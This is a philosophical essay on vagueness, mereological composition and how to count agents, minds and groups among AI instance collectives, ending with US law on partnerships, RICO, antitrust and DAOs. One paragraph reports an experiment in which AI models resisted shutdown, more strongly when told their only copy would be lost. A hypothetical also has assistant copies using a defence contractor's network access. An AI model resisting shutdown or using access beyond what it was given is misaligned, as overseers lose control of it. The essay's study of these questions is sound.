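We can say that there are exactly two things with the sentence "There is an x and there is a y, x is not y, and everything is either x or y." Philosophers call this a numerical sentence, and there is one for every finite number. It contains only logical words, such as "there is", "everything", "or" and "is the same as". If none of these words is vague, the sentence isn't vague either, so it can't be borderline whether there are exactly two things. Therefore, it can't be borderline whether the head and the handle make up a third thing.

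There is a complication about numbers and sets. If they exist, there are infinitely many things in every possible world, and "exactly two" is always false. Sider therefore restricts the sentence to concrete things, writing C for "is concrete":

∃x∃y(Cx & Cy & x ≠ y & ∀z(Cz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

"Concrete" here just means "not a number, not a set", and so on through a list of categories. Korman points out that none of these categories can have borderline instances, or else "concrete" would be vague and so would the sentence.

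### Could "there is" be vague?

Lewis and Sider think vagueness comes from language. Nolan's *Vagueness, Multiplicity and Parts* (2004) quotes Lewis's example of the Australian outback. There are many regions with slightly different borders, and nobody has chosen one of them as the official outback. Lewis then asks what the alternatives would be for "there is".

One reply is that "there is" has a liberal meaning, which covers a half-assembled hammer, and a conservative meaning, which doesn't. Sider (2003) answers in *Against Vague Existence* that we can't describe these two meanings the way we describe the meanings of other vague words. With "bald", we can list the set of people with fewer than 100 hairs, the set with fewer than 101, and so on, and say that a borderline man belongs to some of these sets but not others. To do the same for "there is", we would have to say that there is something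 the liberal meaning covers and the conservative one leaves out. But we would then already be saying that the half-assembled hammer exists, which defenders of vague existence hold isn't definitely true.

They could try to describe the liberal meaning without mentioning the hammer. For instance, on the liberal meaning, "there is something made up of the head and the handle" could be true whenever the head and the handle both exist. Sider objects that this condition concerns only the head and the handle, not a third thing, so it can't be a more exact version of the original sentence. He admits that he has no general proof against such attempts, and calls his answer to one of them "more volley than smash".

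Sider's other argument treats existence as a reference magnet, a natural category that fixes what a word refers to even if people use the word loosely. He thinks no other natural category fits our use of "there is", so the phrase has no rival meanings for us to be undecided between. He offers no further argument that existence is natural in this sense. The two arguments make it hard to believe that "there is" is vague in the way "bald" is, but it could still be vague in some other way.

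Korman also mentions philosophers who think we can't count things until we say what sort of thing we are counting. On their view, "there are exactly two things" is incomplete in the same way as "Jill is ready", which is neither true nor false until we know what she is ready for. If we complete the first sentence with a word such as "hammer", it becomes vague and the argument fails. Korman suggests that a word for a sort of thing that isn't vague might rescue the argument, but "agent" is clearly too vague to do so.

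### Unsettled facts

Another view, held by Korman, is that every word in the numerical sentence is exact, but the sentence is neither true nor false because the world itself is unsettled. He argues that a sentence could be indeterminate as a whole without containing a vague word, just as "Kripke is a kangaroo" is false although no single word makes it false.

Lewis ridicules the idea that existence can be vague, asking what this thing is that sort of exists and sort of doesn't. Korman replies that it can be unsettled whether there is a hammer without there being some object whose existence is unsettled.

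Peter van Inwagen also accepts vagueness in the world. He thinks that things make up a whole only when they are caught up in the life of an organism, and that this is a matter of degree. Sider concedes that his argument isn't aimed at people who think the world itself can be vague. For them, it may be unsettled whether the ten instances in case 50 make up an eleventh thing, and more precise language would not settle it.

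### A third thing that is already there

Even when it is unclear whether certain parts make up a whole, it can be clear how many things exist. Merricks's *Composition and Vagueness* (2005) describes an atom that slowly drifts away from a woman, Alice. At some point it is unclear whether the atom is still part of her, and so whether all the original atoms together make her up. But Alice and the atom both definitely exist throughout. Similarly, if nine AI instances keep to their plan while a tenth gradually stops reading it, we may be unsure whether the tenth still belongs to the group but sure that the group exists.

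The half-assembled hammer seems different, because nothing corresponds to Alice. In *A Flaw in Sider's Vagueness Argument for Perdurantism*, Noonan (2025) argues that if Lewis and Sider are right about vagueness, something must correspond to Alice. The paper extends an objection from Noonan (2010), *A flaw in Sider's vagueness argument for unrestricted mereological composition*.

Suppose a world has two simples (things without parts), a and b, and it is borderline whether anything is made up of them. If vagueness comes from language, then "something is made up of a and b" is true on some ways of making its words exact and false on others. The word "something" is already exact, so the vagueness must come from "made up of". On at least one way of making that phrase exact, something is made up of a and b. It can't be a or b, since neither has parts. So there is definitely a third thing, and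 it is unclear only whether a and b are its parts. The world therefore contains exactly three things, and the argument from counting fails.

Korman describes several views of what the third thing could be. If future objects exist, it could be the finished hammer, although this doesn't help if the carpenter gives up halfway. It could be something that exactly fills the space of the head and handle but doesn't clearly have them as parts. Or, if objects are identical to the regions of space they fill, it could be the larger region.

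Noonan can avoid a sharp line between composition and its absence, because borderline cases lie between them, but his reply still leaves a sharp line between two things and three. Suppose there are two things when the assembly begins and three when it ends. If the number is definite at every stage, it must go from two to three at some exact point.

Noonan also allows that Lewis's original argument may survive, because it doesn't rely on counting. Lewis claimed that "part of" is exact, in which case it can't be vague whether something has a and b as parts. Noonan finds this claim fairly plausible, but Sider wanted an argument that didn't depend on it.

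### Magidor on hidden boundaries

Magidor argues in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* that epistemicists, who think vague words have exact boundaries we can't know, have their own reason to doubt the argument from counting. The argument relies on two conditionals: if the two simples make up something, there are at least three things, and if they don't, there are fewer than three. Suppose both conditionals are definite. It is natural to assume Distribution, the principle that whatever a definite truth implies by a definite conditional is also definite. Then if it were definite how many things there are, it would also be definite whether the simples make up anything. So if composition is borderline, the number of things must be borderline too.

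Magidor argues that epistemicists should reject Distribution. Suppose that "tall" in fact applies to people over 1.8134 metres, and that Harry is 1.814 metres. "Harry is tall" is true but borderline, because a slight difference in how people use "tall" would have made it false. The claim that "tall" applies to people over 1.8134 metres is true because of how people use the word, so it stays true if we hold that usage fixed. Magidor concludes that this claim is definite, though nobody can know it. Together with Harry's height, which is also definite, it implies the borderline claim that Harry is tall.

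Magidor also imagines two atoms 1.05 millimetres apart that are a borderline case of composition, although it is definite how many things there are. The example depends on several controversial assumptions, but Magidor uses it only to show how the argument from counting could fail, which leaves Sider to show that the argument doesn't fail.

### Are cut-offs so bad?

Magidor points out that epistemicists have no special reason to reject the fourth premise, even though they believe that "tall" has an exact boundary. The premise denies that composition has a sharp cut-off, by which Sider means two neighbouring cases such that composition definitely happens in one and definitely doesn't in the other. Epistemicists don't accept that kind of cut-off even for "tall", because they don't think a row of people ordered by height ever has a definitely tall person next to a definitely not tall one.

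Nolan, who is himself a universalist, finds it unclear what is meant by calling an exact limit on composition arbitrary. It would be arbitrary to say that atoms make up a whole if they are no more than 1.34 millimetres apart. But a defender of restricted composition need only say that there is some exact rule, without claiming to know it. If the complaint is that nothing explains the rule, it applies equally to universalism, a basic principle that nobody derives from anything else.

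Nolan also argues that an exact rule can respect our vague intuitions. A dictator who must grant one bald citizen tax-free status each year can make an exact choice, even though "bald" is vague, by naming somebody with no hair. Similarly, an exact rule for composition could count things as composing something if they touch, stick together and move as one, and exclude things that are widely scattered and move independently. We have few clear intuitions about the cases in between, so the rule can draw its line there without contradicting them. A line at case 53 of our series would likewise respect the judgments that case 0 is not a group agent and case 100 is.

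Merricks questions whether the hammer series is the right sort of series. The hormone DHT causes baldness, but if we line men up by their level of DHT, a bald man may stand next to one with a full head of hair. A sharp line is implausible only if the men are ordered by what baldness consists in, which is how much hair they have. Most defenders of restricted composition don't claim to know what determines composition, so they needn't accept that the frames of the film are in the relevant order.

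Merricks then gives a positive reason to expect a cut-off. Suppose every whole whistled, things without parts were silent, and it could never be vague whether something was whistling. As we pushed the handle into the head, we would hear the moment a whole appeared, and nobody would call it arbitrary. Wholes don't whistle, but Merricks argues that if composition is restricted, every whole must have some feature that doesn't reduce to its parts and their arrangement. Otherwise, once we knew all about the parts and their arrangement, it would make no sense to ask whether they make up something. He thinks the feature is the power to cause things that the parts working together do not cause, and suggests that people have it because of their conscious thoughts. By Lewis and Sider's own standards, such a basic feature can't be vague.

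Donald Smith (2006), in *The Vagueness Argument for Mereological Universalism*, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of natural categories. When composition happens, a new thing comes into existence, and this is as significant a division in the world as any. Smith infers that the rule for composition, if there is one, involves only natural properties and is therefore exact. The point at which a new object appears is then not an arbitrary place to draw a line. Smith and Merricks both argue against Sider's fourth premise from his own assumption that existence marks a natural division, which he needs in order to show that "there is" isn't vague.

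The argument therefore doesn't establish universalism, but each way of resisting it brings an unwelcome commitment. Korman stresses that no ordinary solution to the sorites requires these commitments. We can solve the puzzle about "bald" without believing that existence can be unsettled or that there are brute facts about which things make up a whole.

### If a group is the sum of its members

Lewis and Sider's argument concerns physical things. Nolan notes, for example, that no gradual series leads from propositions to puppies. Running instances of a model count as physical things, since each is a process on physical hardware.

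If universalism is true, the ten instances make up something even at stage 1, when they have no contact. So do any three of them, and so do one instance and the Eiffel Tower. If we treat each instance as having no parts, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 things made up of one or more of the ten, namely the instances themselves and 1,013 wholes with two or more members. This number stays the same from stage 1 to stage 5. Sharing a plan may turn one of these wholes into an agent, but it doesn't create a new whole.

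Under universalism, the whole in case 50 definitely exists and only whether it is an agent can be vague, just as a borderline bald man definitely exists and only whether he is bald is vague. The whole's existence is no evidence that it has goals, because the whole that contains the Eiffel Tower exists too. Universalism also leaves open which whole to examine. At stage 4, one whole consists of the ten instances and another also includes their stored plan and memory. The second seems a better candidate for an agent that keeps its goals when its members change.

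If Merricks is right, the ten instances make up an eleventh thing only if that thing does something they don't do together. This test is hard to pass even at stage 5. When the group revises its plan by majority vote, an engineer can explain the result by what each instance read, computed and wrote. The decision may surprise every member and still be entirely their joint work. On this view, there are ten instances acting together in a highly organised way, and no eleventh thing to be unsure about.

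### If a group is something else

There are good reasons to doubt that a group is the sum of its members. If new instances replace all ten members of an AI group by the afternoon and inherit its plan, the group continues, but the afternoon's instances form a different sum from the morning's. The same ten instances could also form two review boards, each with its own plan, memory and voting rule. If one board closes, the other remains, so there seem to be two groups but only one sum. We might reply that each board includes its own stored plan, so the boards have different parts. That reply works better for AI boards than for two human committees with the same members and no records.

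Sider's version of the argument for things that last through time can handle changing members. He considers lists of the parts at each moment, such as these ten instances in the morning and those ten in the afternoon. He asks when there is one thing that has exactly the listed parts at each time and exists only at those times. If only some lists yield such a thing, there is a series from lists that don't to lists that do, and the rest of the argument is the same as before. The conclusion is that every list yields one. If so, a group with changing members definitely exists, and so does something that consists of ten instances in the morning and the Eiffel Tower in the afternoon.

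Noonan thinks this version fails for the same reason as the original. Suppose the afternoon's instances inherit only half of the morning's memory, so that it is unclear whether one group has lasted all day. Sider would say it is then unclear whether there are two things or three, which he considers impossible. Noonan would say there are definitely three, and it is unclear only whether the third consists of the morning's group followed by the afternoon's. Sider can't easily fall back on Lewis's claim that "part of" is exact, because Sider's version needs "part of at a time", and Lewis defended only the exactness of the simpler phrase.

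If groups aren't made up of members at all, we have to drop composition and argue directly about existence:

1. If some ways of organising instances bring a group into existence and others don't, there is a sorites series between them, such as the plans that each bind the ten for an hour longer than the last.
2. The series contains either borderline cases, in which it is unclear whether there is a group, or a cut-off.
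3. Borderline cases would make it unclear how many concrete things there are, which is impossible.
4. A cut-off, say at the 4,000th hour, would be arbitrary.
5. So either every way of organising instances brings a group into existence, or none does.

The answer "none", that no collection of agents forms a group, is much easier to accept than the same answer about composition. People resist nihilism about composition because they are sure that they themselves exist and have parts. Few are as sure that a committee is something in addition to its members, their records and their rules, and H. D. Lewis denied that it is. If the answer were "every", ten AI instances that had never exchanged a message would be a group. So if the restated argument succeeds, it supports the view that groups are not additional things.

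Defenders of groups can reject the third premise by denying that groups are concrete. Groups might then be excluded from the count in the numerical sentence, as numbers and sets are, so an unclear case of a group wouldn't make the count unclear. But the list of exclusions can't include a category with borderline instances, and "group" is such a category. Adding it would make "concrete" vague, so a count of concrete things could still be borderline.

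## How many agents are there in an AI collective?

Even if Lewis and Sider are right that it can never be unclear how many things there are, it can be unclear how many agents there are. With A for "is an agent", we can write "there are exactly two agents" as:

∃x∃y(Ax & Ay & x ≠ y & ∀z(Az → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

A sentence that counts things needs only logical words, but a sentence that counts agents also needs the word "agent", which is vague. If a room contains thirty people, of whom twelve have no hair, fifteen have plenty and three are borderline, the number of people is exactly thirty but the number of bald people is unclear.

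### Ten, eleven or one

At stage 4, the ten instances share a memory and follow a stored plan that they can't change. The number of agents depends on whether each instance is an agent and whether the group is.

| | The group is an agent | The group is not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The instances are agents | 11 | 10 |
| The instances are not agents | 1 | 0 |

People who think a group must be able to revise its plan to be an agent will count ten agents, one for each instance. People who think the plan and memory already guide the group through enough situations will count eleven, the ten instances plus the group, because an instance remains an agent when it joins a group, just as an employee does when joining a company.

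The argument for counting only one agent is that the instances take their goals from the plan and much of their picture of the world from the memory, which makes them look more like parts of a single agent than separate agents working for it. This is the weakest of the three answers, because an engineer can move an instance to another user's task and it will pursue that task instead. Zero is an option only for people who, like Soto and Sonnenschein, doubt that machines are agents.

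Two people who count ten and eleven agents may agree about everything the instances do, so reading more logs may not settle the count. A supervaluationist could say that one, ten and eleven each follow from an admissible way of making "agent" exact. It is then true that there is at least one agent, false that there are exactly five, and neither true nor false that there are ten. Averaging the three counts gives about 7.3, which is wrong under all three definitions.

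### Which instances are in the group?

Membership can be unclear too. Suppose seven instances always follow the plan and the other three follow it about half the time. Each of those three may or may not count as a member, so 2³ = 8 sets of instances could be the group, from the seven alone to all ten. If all eight sets are group agents, there are eighteen agents in total, ten instances and eight groups. On the same assumption, a network with forty doubtful members would contain more than a trillion group agents.

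This is an example of the problem of the many, which Peter Unger introduced in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* quotes David Lewis's version, about a cloud in a blue sky. Because the droplets thin out gradually at the cloud's edge, many slightly different collections of them are equally good candidates to be the cloud. If they all count as clouds, there are many clouds, and if none does, there is no cloud. Unger concluded that there are no clouds. A few philosophers accept the many clouds and say that we ordinarily ignore the extra ones.

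Lewis suggested that we ordinarily count things as one if they are almost identical. This works for clouds, where the candidates differ by only a few droplets, but not for small AI groups, since a set of seven members isn't almost identical to a set of ten. Lewis himself recognized this difficulty in the example of a house with an attached garage. Even if it is unclear whether the garage is part of Fred's house, Fred has exactly one house, although the house with the garage is quite different from the house without it.

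Dan López de Sa, developing another of Lewis's remarks, proposes that we count things separately only if they don't overlap. "There is exactly one house" then means that there is a house and that no house is wholly separate from it. On this proposal, Fred has one house, and our eight candidate groups count as one because they all share seven members.

But the rule gives strange results when we count a group together with its members. If the ten instances and the group are all agents, the rule implies that there is exactly one agent and also that there are exactly ten, but never that there are eleven. It gives one because no agent is wholly separate from the group, and ten because the instances don't overlap one another and no agent is separate from all of them.

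C. S. Sutton's version does better. She thinks we count overlapping things separately if they have very different functions. The group and an instance that repairs one file have different functions, so we count them separately. The eight candidate groups all have the same function, so we count them as one, which makes eleven agents in total. Her rule also explains why two review boards with the same ten members are two groups.

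Supervaluationists have another solution. They say there is exactly one group, because every admissible way of making "group" precise selects one of the eight sets, but there is no fact about which set. We could then be sure there is one group but unable to say whether a mistake by one of the three doubtful instances was a member's mistake.

### Conscious subjects

People who ask how many minds there are often mean conscious subjects, not agents. The two numbers can differ, for example if companies are agents but, as List suspects, not conscious.

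Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, define a subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of a cake and a childhood memory. They imagine a system that changes in tiny steps from something without a brain, such as a simple program, into something that seems clearly conscious. There are four options:

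- the system is a conscious subject all along;
- it never becomes one;
- it suddenly becomes one at an exact point;
- it becomes one without a sharp transition, so that at some stages the number of subjects is neither definitely zero nor definitely one.

Some philosophers who think everything is conscious can choose "all along", and those who think nothing is conscious can choose "never". Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that neither answer is right for every such series. They find a sudden change implausible because a minute difference in structure would then determine whether consciousness is present. Even freezing water passes through intermediate states on close inspection. Anyone who insists on sudden changes must also say that no possible series contains an unclear case. Schwitzgebel and Nelson therefore choose the gradual transition.

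The same reasoning applies to cases between one subject and many. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system in orbit that is connected to 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processors. The whole is plausibly one subject if the connections are dense enough, and plausibly 201 subjects if they are sparse, or 200 if the orbiting system isn't conscious. In between, there may be no definite number. Saying 101 would be misleading because it suggests 101 separate people.

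Many people will object that a borderline subject is inconceivable. Even the faintest experience we imagine is still an experience, and we never seem to imagine half of one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the objector is asking for something contradictory. To imagine what it is like to be a borderline subject, we would have to find one definite thing that it is like, but for a borderline subject there isn't one.

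We also can't imagine experiences that are only partly joined, because imagining them together joins them. A creature whose tentacles were only partly connected to its brain might be able to imagine them if its imagination were also only partly joined. Our failure to imagine such experiences is no more significant than our failure to imagine a bat's echolocation.

This answers the objection but gives us no reason to believe in borderline subjects. The reason has to be that the other three options are implausible.

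### Is the light on or off?

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* explains why it is hard to decide whether consciousness can have borderline cases. Even a dim light is definitely a light, and consciousness seems similar, so any unclarity would lie in our knowledge of other minds. But if consciousness is physical, there also seems to be good reason to expect such cases.

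In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Simon argues that "conscious" has no borderline cases. One premise is that every borderline case has a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. "Earns about $200,000 a year" does this for "rich" in some contexts. Simon's other premise is that we can conceive of zombies, creatures that are physically just like us but have no experiences. A description of somebody's brain and behaviour could equally describe a zombie, which is clearly not conscious, so it can't show that the person is a borderline case. Simon argues that descriptions that rule out zombies can't show this either.

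The argument needs zombies only to be conceivable, not possible, so it avoids a common objection to zombie arguments. Its premise about descriptions is weaker. Consciousness might have a hidden nature that leaves some cases unsettled, even though nobody could see this just by understanding the word. Simon distinguishes borderline cases from indeterminate ones and allows that a word could be indeterminate without being vague. Schwitzgebel and Nelson could therefore accept his conclusion about borderline cases, in his sense, and still say that the number of subjects is sometimes indeterminate.

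Suppose, though, that everything is either definitely conscious or definitely not, and that it is definite how many things there are. Then the number of conscious things must be definite too. Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism* (2025), argues that this number would be absurdly high if people are material objects. A human body has blurred edges, so millions of overlapping collections of particles are equally good candidates for being the same person. If one of them is definitely conscious, the others must be too, because they differ from it by only a few particles.

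Segal thinks supervaluationism helps much less here than with clouds. Supervaluationism gives us one cloud because the meaning of "cloud" rules out two clouds that overlap almost completely, but nothing in the meaning of "conscious" rules out two conscious things that overlap like that. He takes the problem as a serious argument that we aren't material objects, but someone more confident that we are material objects could take it as a reason to accept that consciousness is vague.

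Integrated information theory avoids both an unclear number of subjects and millions of extra ones. It identifies consciousness with the integration of information in a physical system, and when systems overlap, only the one with the highest score is conscious. The number of subjects is therefore always a whole number, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that tiny differences in structure can then change it enormously. Suppose, for example, that ten instances each score 5.00 and the group they form scores 4.99. There are then ten subjects, but one extra connection that raised the group's score to 5.01 would reduce the number to one.

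### Seventeen copies of an assistant

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to count agents so that the law can direct penalties at the right ones. They imagine that in 2030 somebody accepts Claude's offer to speed up their home internet. Claude launches seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out a cluster of cheap agents that use a third model. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection. It isn't clear whether the original Claude and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

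Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This resembles John Locke's approach to persons, on which mental states belong to the same thinker if they interact in the right way. The beliefs and desires needn't be conscious, because for legal purposes the bundle only has to behave as if it is rationally pursuing goals.

They explain why with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty keeps doing wrong. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

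Arbel and colleagues admit that it is very difficult to find coherent bundles in swarms of AI agents. Part of the difficulty is that we may not know the agents' goals, since two instances can behave alike while pursuing different ones. But even if we knew all the facts, the principle would sometimes give no clear number of agents.

For example, suppose Betty cares about Anna to some extent, so that a fine on Anna bothers her w times as much as the same fine on herself. If Betty would gain 6 from a fraud for which Anna would be fined 10, she will refrain if 10w is more than 6, which means w must be above 0.6. If she would gain 8, w must be above 0.8. If w is 0.7, a fine on Anna prevents the smaller fraud but not the larger one. We can therefore work out which penalties will deter Betty even if we can't say whether the twins are one agent or two.

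Bundles can also contain smaller bundles. The eighteen Claudes all share the aim of improving the connection. Five of them might share a narrower aim and a set of test results, while each has its own notes and next step. The principle doesn't determine whether we should count the largest bundle, the smallest ones or all of them.

Another difficulty is that some goals refer to the agent who has them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied if a friend climbs it. If each Claude wants the connection improved, they share a goal, but if each wants to be the one who improves it, they are rivals. An instruction to improve the connection fits either goal, and the copies may behave the same way until they get in one another's way. There may be no fact about which goal a copy has if its training never distinguished between the two.

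An experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, offers some evidence about whether models care about their copies. Some models that had already resisted being shut down resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is weak, because the models may have responded to the dramatic wording. Even if the interpretation is right, the concern might be partial, like Betty's.

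### Adding up welfare

If AI systems can be well or badly off, a collective's total welfare is unclear when it is unclear how many subjects it contains. Suppose a stage 4 collective is in distress, and each subject in it has a welfare of −2. The total is −2 if there is one subject, −20 if there are ten and −22 if there are eleven. Now suppose we can relieve either the collective's distress or the same degree of distress in five people, whose total is −10. Other things being equal, we should help the people if the collective is one subject, and the collective if it is ten or eleven. Measuring the severity of the distress more accurately wouldn't settle which to help.

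Counting the group as an eleventh agent also risks counting the same suffering twice, because the group's distress may consist entirely in its members' distress. The group adds to the total only if it has experiences of its own.

Segal discusses a stranger result of counting overlapping subjects. If there are millions of conscious beings wherever we see one person, then, other things being equal, a donated kidney should go to the patient with the larger surface area, because saving that patient saves more conscious beings. Luke Roelofs replies that we should count almost identical beings as one when we count how many an act benefits. Segal sees no reason to count this way in moral decisions. The absurdity of the kidney result favours Roelofs's rule, but the rule doesn't help with collectives such as the seven and the ten, which aren't almost identical.

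We might instead count experiences, so we needn't decide how many subjects there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe two pairs of alien brains that share some tissue. In one pair, each brain has a million experiences of its own and the two share one more. In the other pair, the brains share a million experiences and each has one of its own.

| | Experiences in each brain | Total if we add the two brains | Total if we count each experience once |
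|---|---|---|---|
| One shared experience | 1,000,001 | 2,000,002 | 2,000,001 |
| A million shared experiences | 1,000,001 | 2,000,002 | 1,000,002 |

Adding the brains separately makes the two pairs equal. Counting each experience once gives the second pair about half as much, which fits Schwitzgebel and Nelson's view that the second pair is plausibly a single, slightly divided subject. But they also say there seems to be no single right way to divide a stream of consciousness into separate experiences. The method also leaves open whether ten instances that process exactly the same text would have one experience or ten.

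Estimates of the number of digital minds have the same problem. Arbel and colleagues cite a prediction by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that there will be "billions of these agents", but that number means little until we know what counts as one. Suppose a company runs a million instances of one model in 100,000 collectives of ten. There is one candidate mind if we count models, 100,000 if we count collectives, a million if we count instances, and 1.1 million if we count both instances and collectives.

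Whether any of these candidates is conscious is a further question. If we think each of a million instances has a 1% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious instances is 10,000. Averaging over the different ways of counting is harder to justify, because it treats one of them as correct but unknown, an assumption that epistemicists can accept but supervaluationists can't. A forecaster can avoid that dispute by giving a separate estimate for each way of counting.

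## How does law draw lines around loosely organised groups?

A judge has to give one verdict, whereas a forecaster can give a separate estimate for each way of counting agents. The judge must decide whether a customer can sue a group and whether its members have to pay one another's debts. US courts have often had to decide such questions about groups that never registered as legal entities. Those cases concern people and companies, and US law doesn't treat an AI instance as a person, so the cases apply to AI collectives only by analogy or through the people who own the instances.

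### Partners who never meant to be partners

American law has described partnerships in two ways. The Uniform Partnership Act of 1914, a model statute that nearly every state adopted, mostly treated a partnership as just its partners. If one of them left, the partnership dissolved, even if the others carried on the business. Lawyers call this the aggregate theory, meaning only that the law deals with the partners one by one. Under the revised Act of 1997, a partnership is "an entity distinct from its partners", and it usually survives when one of them leaves.

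The drafters of the 1997 Act wanted to remove practical problems, such as the need for a new deed to the partnership's land whenever a partner came or went, and hadn't discovered anything new about shops and law firms. The law also doesn't consistently treat a partnership as either a separate entity or a collection of partners. Even the 1914 Act let a partnership hold land in its own name, and a modern partnership generally pays no federal income tax, because each partner pays tax on a share of the profit.

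Under the 1997 Act, people can also form a partnership without intending to. Two friends who run a market stall together and split the profit are partners, each personally liable for the stall's debts, even if neither has heard of partnership law. Unlike Tuomela's house-painting couple, they needn't think of themselves as a group.

People can share profits, decisions and property to different extents, so co-ownership is a matter of degree. Under the Act, courts presume that anyone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, unless the money is an ordinary payment such as wages, rent or the repayment of a loan. This lets them decide many doubtful cases without finding the exact point at which two people become co-owners.

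### Thieves without a leader

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United States* (2009) concerned a much looser group. In the 1990s a core of thieves, with recruits who came and went, stole from banks in four states, usually from night-deposit boxes. Before each theft they met to plan, gathered tools such as crowbars and walkie-talkies, and chose a lookout and a driver. They seem to have had no leader and no long-term plan. Prosecutors charged one of them, Edmund Boyle, under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which makes it a crime to conduct the affairs of an "enterprise" through a pattern of racketeering. The statute's definition of an enterprise includes groups of people who are merely "associated in fact".

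Boyle argued that an enterprise needs features such as a hierarchy, fixed roles or regular meetings. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that, to count as an enterprise, an informal group needs a purpose and relationships among its members, and must last long enough to pursue that purpose. The group can decide by majority vote, consensus or a show of strength, its members can swap roles, and it can go quiet between bursts of crime. The dissenting justices would have limited the term to business-like entities.

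Purpose, relationships and longevity resemble goals, integration and persistence, but the Court required only a little of each. The thieves were like the ten instances at stage 3, which divide a single task by agreement, except that the thieves did so repeatedly. Nothing about the group seems to have determined what it would have done if banks had got rid of night-deposit boxes. By Pettit's standard, the group was closer to the rescuers on the beach than to a company.

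Congress left "enterprise" open in RICO, though it could have set a minimum number of people. A statute it passed alongside RICO defines an illegal gambling business as one that involves at least five. Under RICO, the jury decides whether there was an enterprise, and it must acquit unless the evidence convinces it beyond reasonable doubt. This rule is meant for jurors who are unsure of the facts, but it works just as well for jurors who know all the facts and are unsure whether the vague word applies.

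The low requirements are easier to accept because the jury convicted Boyle, a member, and not the group. Nobody therefore had to ask whether the group could understand a charge or pay a fine.

### Companies that share an office

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sues over deceptive selling, often faces several registered companies that seem to be one business. Suppose one company makes misleading phone calls about debt relief, a second takes the payments and a third holds the money. The first has no money to refund customers, and the third never misled anybody. If a court finds that the three are a "common enterprise", each is liable for what the others did.

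Courts typically ask whether the companies share officers and staff, are under common control, use the same offices, mix their funds and advertise together. No single factor is decisive and the factors have no fixed weights, so two judges could reasonably disagree about a middling case, just as two people could reasonably rank collectives A, B and C differently. These signs of integration help to show whether the companies are separate only to keep the money out of customers' reach.

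### Thirty-two teams and one hat licence

In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court faced the reverse question of whether one company was really many. The league's 32 teams have separate owners, and each team owns its name and logo. In 1963 the teams formed a company, NFL Properties, to license their logos. For decades it let several manufacturers make caps, but in 2000 the teams authorised exclusive licences, and the company gave Reebok a ten-year one for headwear.

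American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence, sued the National Football League under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single firm can't make an agreement with itself, so the league replied that it and its teams were one enterprise, at least when they licensed logos. Two lower courts accepted this, and the appeals court pointed out that no team can produce a football game alone.

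The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that the test is whether the arrangement joins separate decision-makers who might otherwise compete, not whether the teams seem like one firm "in any metaphysical sense". To a hat maker, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are two possible suppliers of logos, and an exclusive joint licence leaves only one seller. This is true even though the teams need one another, just as an agreement between a nut manufacturer and a bolt manufacturer is still an agreement even though nuts are useless without bolts. If forming a company were enough to escape the statute, any cartel could form one to sell its members' products.

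In *Copperweld* (1984), the Court had already held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because a single centre of decision-making controls both. *American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay 2019) explains that in the earlier cases several entities turned out to be one decision-maker, while in *American Needle* an apparently single entity might have been several. The number of registered companies does not settle either kind of case.

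Calling the licence an agreement didn't make it illegal. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", which means weighing their actual effects on competition, and the U.S. Supreme Court expected many of the teams' joint decisions to pass. Exactly where courts draw the line between agreements and other conduct is therefore less important, because deciding that something is an agreement usually leads to a further question of degree.

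This test can give a very different answer from a philosopher's test for group agency. Suppose ten rival shops let a stage 5 group of ten AI instances set all their prices. The instances may well be one agent, but under section 1 the arrangement still joins ten shops that would otherwise compete. If one shop owned all ten instances, section 1 would not apply to their dealings with one another, even if they kept disagreeing and never became a group agent.

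### Groups run by token holders

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens they hold. Software on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers, carries out much of what they decide. Of these cases, DAOs are the closest to an AI collective, because software does part of the work and the membership is always changing.

The first rulings on DAOs were tentative. In 2023, according to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles*, a federal court in California decided that a complaint gave adequate grounds for suing bZx DAO as a general partnership. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, then won a judgment against bZx DAO's successor, Ooki DAO. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* reports that the court ruled the regulator had pleaded enough facts to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated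 association under California law. But this was a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond, so nobody tested the regulator's account on the DAO's behalf.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* has gone further. Lido DAO runs a service on the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought about 130 of its tokens on an exchange and lost money. In December 2023 he sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought tokens (Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures), claiming that the tokens were securities that should have been federally registered.

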